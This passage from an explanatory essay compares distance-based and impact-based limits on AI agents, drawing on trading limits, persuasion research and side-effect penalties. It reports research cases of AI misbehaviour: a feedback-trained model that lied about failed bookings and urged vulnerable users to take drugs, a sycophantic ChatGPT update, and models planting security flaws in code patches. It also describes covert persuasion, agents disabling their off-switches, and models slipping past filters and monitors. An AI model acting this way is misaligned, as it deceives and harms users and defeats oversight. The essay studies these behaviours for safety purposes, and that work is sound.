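Even a hard limit on value does not directly limit losses. In 2022, Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake. The same percentage loss on a mistaken basket just under the new $4 billion limit would be about $137 million, nearly three times as much. The right limit therefore depends on how quickly the firm can notice a mistake and how much its own sales move the price.

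An agent that knows the limits could also work around them. The American rule makes each broker responsible for its own customers' totals, so someone who trades through ten brokers may have ten separate limits. A limit that protects a broker's capital may also do little to protect anyone else. For 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones, but their gains and losses did not count towards Knight's limits.

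## Persuasion: small average changes and a few vulnerable people

A broker can limit the monetary value of its orders, but nobody has a comparable limit for sentences that change someone's mind. Some people are much easier to influence than others, so a chatbot could treat nearly everyone normally and still do serious harm to a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced such a chatbot by training it to please simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

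### Targeting 2% of simulated users

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well almost all the time. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

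When every simulated user rewarded bad conduct, the model developed harmful habits within a few rounds. If a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded. When users were considering whether to take up gambling or smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users to take drugs or steal.

The researchers then made the therapy chats more realistic by having only some users reward this kind of encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and still gave the others appropriate advice.

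In a run with 10% vulnerable users, the researchers tested the model on two profiles of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was too tired to work. When he was described as taking the chatbot's words as absolute truth, the model told him to take a small dose. When he was described as open to other ways of managing stress, the model challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

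The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the profile didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, so the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

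### How an average hides the change

Suppose a developer limits the KL divergence from the reference policy on average over all users. A model that diverges by 5 nats with 2% of users, and not at all with the rest, has an average divergence of

0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.1 nats

For the 2%, 5 nats are enough to turn a reply that the reference policy gives once in 148 conversations into a certainty, or to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million reply to 41%. An average over users can therefore be small even when behaviour towards a few people has changed completely, much as the average over tokens was small despite the silent teacher's change of behaviour.

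The table assumes that the reference policy gives a certain harmful reply once in a million conversations, whoever the user is.

| How the model diverges | Average KL, in nats | Harmful replies to targeted users | Harmful replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 0.1 nats with everyone | 0.1 | No targeting | 1.2% |
| By 5 nats with 2% of users | 0.1 | 41% | 0.82% |
| By 13.8 nats with one user in 1,000 | 0.014 | 100% | 0.1% |

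The average limit does restrict the total number of harmful replies, and that total is lower when the model concentrates them on a few users. But if only the vulnerable 2% would follow the bad advice, the model in the second row harms about 35 times as many people as the one in the first. Optimisation also favours this concentration, because harmful replies to the other 98% would lower the model's ratings.

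A likelihood-ratio cap on whole conversations is harder to evade this way because it applies to each user separately. With a cap of ten, even a vulnerable user would get the harmful reply at most once in 100,000 conversations. Chi-squared divergence is also an average over users, but it rises to 2.9 if the model always gives the one-in-148 reply to 2% of users.

The 5-nat figure is only an illustration. The original model so rarely encouraged anyone to take drugs that the trained model may have been much more than 5 nats from it with vulnerable users. The experiment shows that training can produce selective harm, but not that the harm would fit within a sensible budget.

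### Remedies that hid the problem or moved it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy worked.

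They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy chats, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

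When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores on the public tests were no different from the original model's. The test questions contained nothing that would trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer who read 100 random conversations from the training population would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user, but would still need to recognise the reply as harmful.

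None of this involved real people, and some of the set-up was artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from the experiment how large that minority is or how strongly real feedback would push a model towards harming those users.

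### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with real users. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April 2025. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

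The usual behaviour tests gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. It trusted the positive results over the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT supplied affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

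OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

A test based on average approval can count this kind of harm as success. Suppose 2% of users go from approving of 50% of replies to 90% because the model now encourages their worst ideas, and nobody else's ratings change. Overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement.

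OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but it published no measure of how far the new model was from the old one. The episode is good evidence that ordinary tests can miss a harmful change, but without that measure it is weak evidence about distance-based bounds. The change was also broad enough for people to notice within days, so it wasn't a case of hidden targeting. A change in how the model treated only one user in 10,000 would have been much harder to notice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so one in 10,000 would have been 50,000 people.

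### How far chatbots move volunteers

Researchers have measured chatbots' influence on people mostly by paying participants to discuss politics with them. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Depending on the version, GPT-4o shifted their ratings by about 9 to 12 points more than a control group's, and around 40% of the effect remained a month later.

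The most effective instruction, to give facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the models to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results suggest that a chatbot doesn't need to know a person well to change their politics, though they don't rule out that a few people are unusually easy to exploit.

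Opinions about candidates seem harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had about 2,300 participants. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports a shift there of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation. Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads* reports shifts of around ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia points out that all the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect on a real campaign is uncertain.

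### Did stronger persuasion need different text?

If a chatbot becomes more persuasive only by writing in a conspicuously different way, people can notice the change, and a distance measure will probably detect it. Much of the evidence suggests that more persuasive chatbots do write differently. In the British study, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 6, and 30% of their claims were wrong, compared with 16%.

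An experiment that limited reply length gives stronger evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to about the same length and speed as the debaters, its claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

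However, the British study also included a test in which the text changed much less. At each turn, a model wrote 12 replies, and a reward model selected the one it scored as most persuasive. This method can make no reply more than 12 times as probable, and the KL divergence is at most about 1.6 nats per reply, or 11 nats over a conversation with seven replies. Selecting replies this way raised the persuasive effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an early version of GPT-4o.

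The chosen replies contained only about one extra claim per conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, so the extra claims account for only a small part of the gain. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 is a correlation, not a measured effect. Still, this is decent evidence that a model can become noticeably more persuasive by choosing among replies it might have written anyway. The gain was far from drastic, though, and it nearly disappeared for the commercial models, which gained nothing on average from choosing among 12 replies and 0.8 points from choosing among 20.

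Facts also seem to matter less for what people do than for what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures. A monitor that only counted claims could therefore miss a chatbot that was good at getting people to act. But the chatbot was openly arguing for something in all these conversations, so they don't show that it could do the same unnoticed.

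### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They instructed it to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

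| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But low exposure explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who received the arguments was just 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

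Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. These results are the best evidence against the claim that nearly normal conversation can drastically change political opinions. However, Velez and colleagues only instructed the model to persuade covertly, and a model trained specifically for this might do better.

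The experiment could also easily have missed an effect on a small minority. If the chatbot had moved 2% of the covert group by a full standard deviation and nobody else, the average shift would have been 0.02 standard deviations, which is below the margin of error of about 0.035.

### Biased writing suggestions

People may be easier to influence when they are writing than when they are reading. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about social media and found that a biased writing assistant shifted their opinions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, extended this to other issues with 2,582 people. Participants moved towards the assistant's opinions, and most were unaware of it.

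Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is about ten times the shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion. This may be partly because everyone in these experiments had to write about the issue and so saw the suggestions. Warnings about the bias did not help. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people were in effect writing the biased views themselves.

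The objection to distance-based bounds is strong here. A writing assistant might pick a side at random for each user and make suggestions for that side throughout. If each user moves half a point towards the suggestions, the shifts cancel out and average opinion doesn't change. If the assistant instead always picks the same side, average opinion moves by half a point, even though half the users would have received the same suggestions anyway. Yet the KL divergence for each user is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and no suggestion becomes more than twice as probable.

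A limit on each user's conversations can't prevent this, because the harm comes from pushing everyone in the same direction. A limit on the total over all users would prevent it but, as with long tasks, would leave the assistant hardly any room to change, since a total of 1 nat shared among a million people is a millionth of a nat each.

### Small effects in a close vote

Small political effects can add up in the same way. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, 2 million of them use a certain chatbot, and half of those users oppose the side it favours. If the chatbot changes the votes of 1% of these opponents, 10,000 people switch sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 20,000 votes, enough to turn any defeat closer than 50.1% to 49.9% into a win for the favoured side.

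The covert experiment's central estimate of 1% is very uncertain, with plausible values ranging from 3.7 points in the intended direction to 1.6 points in the opposite one. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election, but they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues or in a prominent election, where opinions are harder to move.

A bias that is the same for everyone is easy to find by comparing many conversations. If the writing assistant picked sides at random, the chance that 20 users would all get suggestions for the same side would be about one in 500,000. An auditor who tested the assistant with 20 invented users would almost certainly detect the bias. The chatbot that harmed 2% of its users would be harder to catch, because there is a 67% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen users would be vulnerable.

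## Penalising an agent for its effects on the world

A developer who worries about a writing assistant's effect on public opinion could measure opinion directly, but only if they already know to watch for that effect. Researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of consequences that could be used to discourage large changes of any kind, including kinds nobody thought to list.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two tasks. A robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Another agent has to make an omelette. Both would break something by default, but the robot can go round the vase at the cost of a little time, while nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. An outright ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they use a penalty instead. At each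 step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the time saved by walking into the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

### Relative reachability

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can never get back, and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count everything else that the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a predictable world it is γ^n if the fastest route takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and zero if there is no route. Relative reachability is then

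d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In one test, a box blocked the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route meant pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, and a slightly longer one meant pushing it aside. Neither push could be exactly undone, so the simple penalty treated them alike, and the agent with that penalty took the shorter route. The agent with the relative reachability penalty pushed the box aside, which left more states within reach.

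The average over states still doesn't grow evenly with the damage. Suppose a room holds 100 vases that nobody can mend, and γ is 1. Breaking the first vase makes half of all possible states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second raises it to 0.75, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. If the penalty instead measured how well the agent could still pursue 100 separate goals, one for keeping each vase whole, every breakage would add the same amount.

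### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, made this move from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

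Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × Penalty / Scale

Suppose a robot on a grid has to get past a crate. Each of three auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 for every step on which it is met. The discount factor is 0.9, so a goal that takes n steps to meet is worth 10 × 0.9^n. If the robot does nothing now, it could reach its charger in three steps, move the crate to mark A in four, or move it to mark B in five.

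| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push the crate aside | Push the crate into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the charger | 7.29 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Crate on mark A | 6.56 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Crate on mark B | 5.90 | 5.31 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2.05 | 13.20 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

With λ at 0.67, the default used by Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 0.07 for pushing the crate aside and 0.45 for pushing it into the corner. If the corner route reaches a reward of 1 in five steps instead of seven, the time saved adds only 0.11, which is less than the 0.38 difference in penalty, so the robot pushes the crate aside.

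The penalty counts gains in ability, including the improved access to mark A, as well as losses. Gains count because an agent that disables its off switch when its designers are about to use it becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains can also get in the way of changes that people want.

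Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with a different mistake to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests. The full version of AUP passed all five, although its auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to the states of the grid. A simpler version passed the crate test with as few as five random goals. This suggests that, in these worlds, the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together.

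The agents that passed had a perfect model of their world, and the simpler version, which learned by trial and error, failed the off-switch test. The original form of relative reachability failed two of the tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and also counted gains. The results are therefore stronger evidence that those two choices matter than that goals work better than states.

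Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a larger and more complex set of simulated worlds.

### Adjusting the weight during use

The designer still has to choose λ. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the natural method of starting with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes its task. This assumes that the agent is both safe and useful over some range of λ, and that people would notice if they had lowered λ past that range.

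Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight continuously instead. They also replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be anything that gives an action a score, such as a small language model that reviews code. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between its score and the score of a cautious baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest value of usefulness minus λ times the penalty, observes the resulting loss (a number from 0 to 1), and updates the weight:

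new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the loss rate that the user accepts and η sets the size of each adjustment. Let λ₀ be the starting weight, and let λ* be a weight high enough that the system always takes the baseline action. Theorem 4.10 then says that over n decisions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

The proof starts by adding up the updates, which gives a weight of λ₀ + η × (total loss − nα) after n decisions. Whenever the weight is at least λ*, the system takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, so the weight can't exceed λ* + η. This bounds the total loss, and dividing the bound by n gives the theorem.

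The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, that every other action receives some penalty, and that someone observes each loss. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero, and no weight on the penalty will stop the agent from taking it.

Overman and Bayati's main test used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the baseline. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the result of choosing between the low-effort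 and high-effort patches by flipping a coin, weighted so that the same share of flaws gets through.

| Accepted rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Issues solved | Issues solved by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

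The actual rates follow the targets closely, though the update rule would produce roughly the right rate even with poor overseers, because it keeps raising the weight after failures. Good overseers should let the system solve more issues at the same rate of flaws, but the gain over the coin was at most 1.2 percentage points. At the 5% setting, the system solved seven more issues than the cautious baseline and accepted 15 flawed patches.

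The method was more impressive when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% for 100 issues and then lowered it again. During those 100 issues, the method's rate of flawed patches was 6.1%, against a target of 5%. When the same overseers instead voted on each patch, with a threshold that also adapted, the rate was 18.2%.

They also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tempt players to lie, steal and betray. In one game, a target of 15% cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. However, the baseline in each scene was the action with the fewest violations, as judged by the same model that counted violations for the results. A developer would often have no such model for choosing a baseline.

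A further test compared the method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals an agent could harm varied with the season. Both methods caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, but the one with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for fixed-weight AUP.

All of this controls how often harm happens, but the main worry about distance-based bounds is a rare and very large harm. The loss is capped at 1, whether the agent leaks a password or destroys a company. With a target of 5%, one such loss raises the weight only as much as 19 safe decisions lower it, so a long run of safe decisions gives the agent more freedom. The guarantee also takes hold slowly. If λ* is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/n, which doesn't fall below one in a million until the system has made 11 million decisions. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well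 suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### What counts as doing nothing?

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer ate the sushi, nobody could restore the starting state. Agents that used this baseline with either of the two main penalties took the sushi off the belt.

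Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by asking at every step what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point on. Naiff and Goel think this may go too far, since an agent should undo some of its effects. For example, a robot that opens the front door to fetch the groceries should close it again.

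Comparing one step at a time can also miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. To get the proper penalty of about 250, the designer has to compare two longer futures in which the agent does nothing after its first move. That requires a world model that can predict the delayed effect.

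Sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then someone has to define a sensible default for every task. A security company has a similar problem, since sending no updates leaves its customers open to new attacks. Overman and Bayati found that four ways of choosing the baseline patch all gave a rate of flaws within 1.1 points of the target. This shows that the weight adapts to different baselines, but not that a harmless baseline always exists.

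### Many small effects

The step-by-step baseline resets to the agent's current state at each step, but an agent that does damage gradually still receives a larger total penalty than one that does it all at once. Suppose each step destroys 1% of the agent's remaining ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. After 300 steps, about 5% is left. With λ at 0.67, the 300 small penalties add up to 2.0, while destroying the same 95% in one step would incur a penalty of 0.64.

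If the designer instead banned only actions that changed the agent's abilities by more than 5%, all 300 steps would be allowed. Even under a penalty of 0.0067 per step, the agent will continue if each step's reward is larger. And if 300 separate agents take one step each, none of them is penalised for the total effect.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a broader version of this concern. He doubted that a catastrophe would come from an AI having a large impact when people wanted a small one. He thought it more likely that the world would change faster and faster, with many AI systems doing roughly what people had asked, until nobody understood it well enough to steer it. A penalty on unusually large effects would do little to prevent this.

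### Does chaos make every action enormous?

In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a LessWrong discussion, Turner asked other researchers why they doubted this line of work. Daniel Filan answered that any computer that does something important gives off heat, which alters the weather. People then do things at slightly different times, meet different partners and have different children. Filan did not see how a measure could exclude these effects unless it described the world in nearly the same terms that people use to judge it, and thought that anyone who could supply those terms might as well teach the agent human values directly.

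Restricting the measure to large objects doesn't help. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI calculates that its work has unbalanced the Earth very slightly, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison.

Turner replied that AUP compares how well the agent could do at various goals, not states of the world. An agent can't put the air molecules in a room into a chosen arrangement whether it acts or not, so a goal about their arrangement should hardly affect the penalty. Turner expected the penalty to depend mostly on power, because gaining or losing a lot of it makes almost any goal easier or harder.

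Krakovna had listed air molecules as her main concern, and she found parts of Turner's explanation too vague to assess. But she agreed that an agent could preserve its options even in a chaotic world, provided that irrelevant details did not dominate the choice of goals. She also warned that if hard-to-predict effects were exempt, an agent might deliberately cause harm through them. Naiff and Goel similarly worry that an agent could distort its own model of the world until its plans appear to have little impact.

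Turner's reply is fairly convincing for an AI that tries to seize resources or resist shutdown. The penalty offers less protection against the harms in the earlier cases. Giving the police a false tip or advising one vulnerable user to take a drug barely changes an agent's power, so with random auxiliary goals the penalty for either would probably be tiny.

### Who chooses the goals?

To protect that user, someone must choose a goal that depends on the user's health. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise the agent for changing them. They think choosing what to track may be easier than teaching an agent human values. People who disagree about whether a war is justified can still agree that it is a major event. A designer can also be cautious by counting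 an effect as large if anyone considers it large.

Measures also differ in whose abilities they cover. AUP protects the agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, whereas *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes rewarding an agent for its effects on what others can do. Measuring only the agent's own abilities leaves a loophole. If the agent builds a second agent that it doesn't control, the second can gain power without any change in the first one's abilities. Naiff and Goel note that the loophole applies to penalties for gaining ability but not to penalties for losing it. Tracking features of the world would avoid the loophole, because changes would count whichever agent caused them.

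### Usefulness outside simulations

Rohin Shah, quoted by another participant in the LessWrong discussion, thought it hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. Wei Dai was concerned about the same trade-off, because AUP seemed to aim only at preventing catastrophes. An AI that was safe only because of AUP could therefore not safely do ordinary work, such as inventing a better widget. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies that critics in general may be faulting impact penalties for not doing things they weren't designed to do. Turner later broadly agreed with the pessimism about practical use, but still thought the research was valuable for understanding why agents seek power.

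*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured the trade-off with language-model agents that did favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. In situations designed to tempt the agents, a penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of requested favours that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. That drop seems acceptable, but nearly a quarter of the tempting cases still led to harm, even though the researchers had specified exactly which harm to penalise.

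Measuring effects in general is much harder. Relative reachability considers how easily each state can be reached from every other. A robot and two different crates on a ten-by-ten grid can be arranged in 970,200 ways, which gives nearly a trillion pairs of states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) scales better because it needs only one set of values for each goal.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that impact measures suit only simple environments, because nobody can observe the full state of the real world. Osogami would instead regulate agents' actions. In the simplest version, if experience shows that agents are very safe when they take up to 99 actions in a row without supervision, they may take 100. This is another distance-based bound, with distance measured by the number of actions. It assumes that designers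 can exclude any action that would be harmful by itself in normal conditions. But the agent that submitted the false police tip needed only one final click, and the same click was harmless on a practice site.

### Where distance and consequence meet

Distance and consequence are less separate than they seem. An integral probability metric, as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) defines it, is the largest difference in the average of any function from a chosen class:

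d(P, Q) = max over g in the class of |average of g under P − average of g under Q|

If P and Q are outcome distributions and each g is a way of scoring harm, this is the largest difference in expected harm between P and Q under any g in the class.

Suppose the parcel company distinguishes three outcomes. Last year, couriers handed 90% of parcels to the customer and left 9.9% with a neighbour, and 0.1% of deliveries ended in an accident that injured someone. Under policy A, couriers leave more parcels with neighbours, and the figures become 80%, 19.9% and 0.1%. Under policy B, couriers hurry, and the figures become 89%, 9.9% and 1.1%.

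| Harms in the class | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Every harm that can be scored from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Inconvenience only, at £5 for each parcel left with a neighbour | £0.50 | £0 |
| Inconvenience, and injury at £1 million for each accident | £0.50 | £10,000 |

The first row, total variation distance, covers every possible harm, but it makes the harmless policy look ten times as different as the dangerous one because it allows for the possibility that leaving a parcel with a neighbour is as bad as injuring someone. The second row, a consequence measure, misses the accidents completely because nobody listed them. The third row gives the right answer, but only because someone knew about accidents and roughly how bad they were.

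The measures in earlier cases also differ in how many harms they cover. A total variation limit on occupancy measures guards against every bounded harm, while a limit on money lost guards against only one. AUP is in between, and its class is the set of auxiliary goals. However, it adds up the differences across these goals instead of taking the largest, and it assumes that the agent switches to each goal in turn.

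KL divergence is outside this range. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) proves that total variation is essentially the only distance that is both an integral probability metric and a member of the family that includes KL and chi-squared divergence. Therefore, no list of harms, however long, can reproduce a KL limit.

A developer who can't list every harm may still know which outcomes resemble each other. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) describes the Wasserstein distance, whose class contains every function whose values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between those outcomes. The developer sets these distances. If a parcel in the customer's hands is 1 unit from a parcel at a neighbour's, and an accident is 1,000 units from both, policy A scores 0.1 and policy B scores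 10. This method covers many unlisted harms, but it depends on the distances being right. If the developer puts accidents only 2 units away, policy B scores 0.02, and policy A, which is harmless, again looks worse.

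## Checking what a tool call would do before it runs

A language-model agent mostly affects the world through tool calls. To send a message, make a payment or delete a file, it writes the name of a tool and the details of the request, and another program carries out the request. A developer can add a check before that program runs the request. The check only has to estimate the consequences of one call, which is much easier than measuring the agent's effect on the whole world.

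### Labels for tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Whoever supplies a tool can label whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with outside systems. The program that runs the agent might then let read-only calls through and show a warning before destructive ones.

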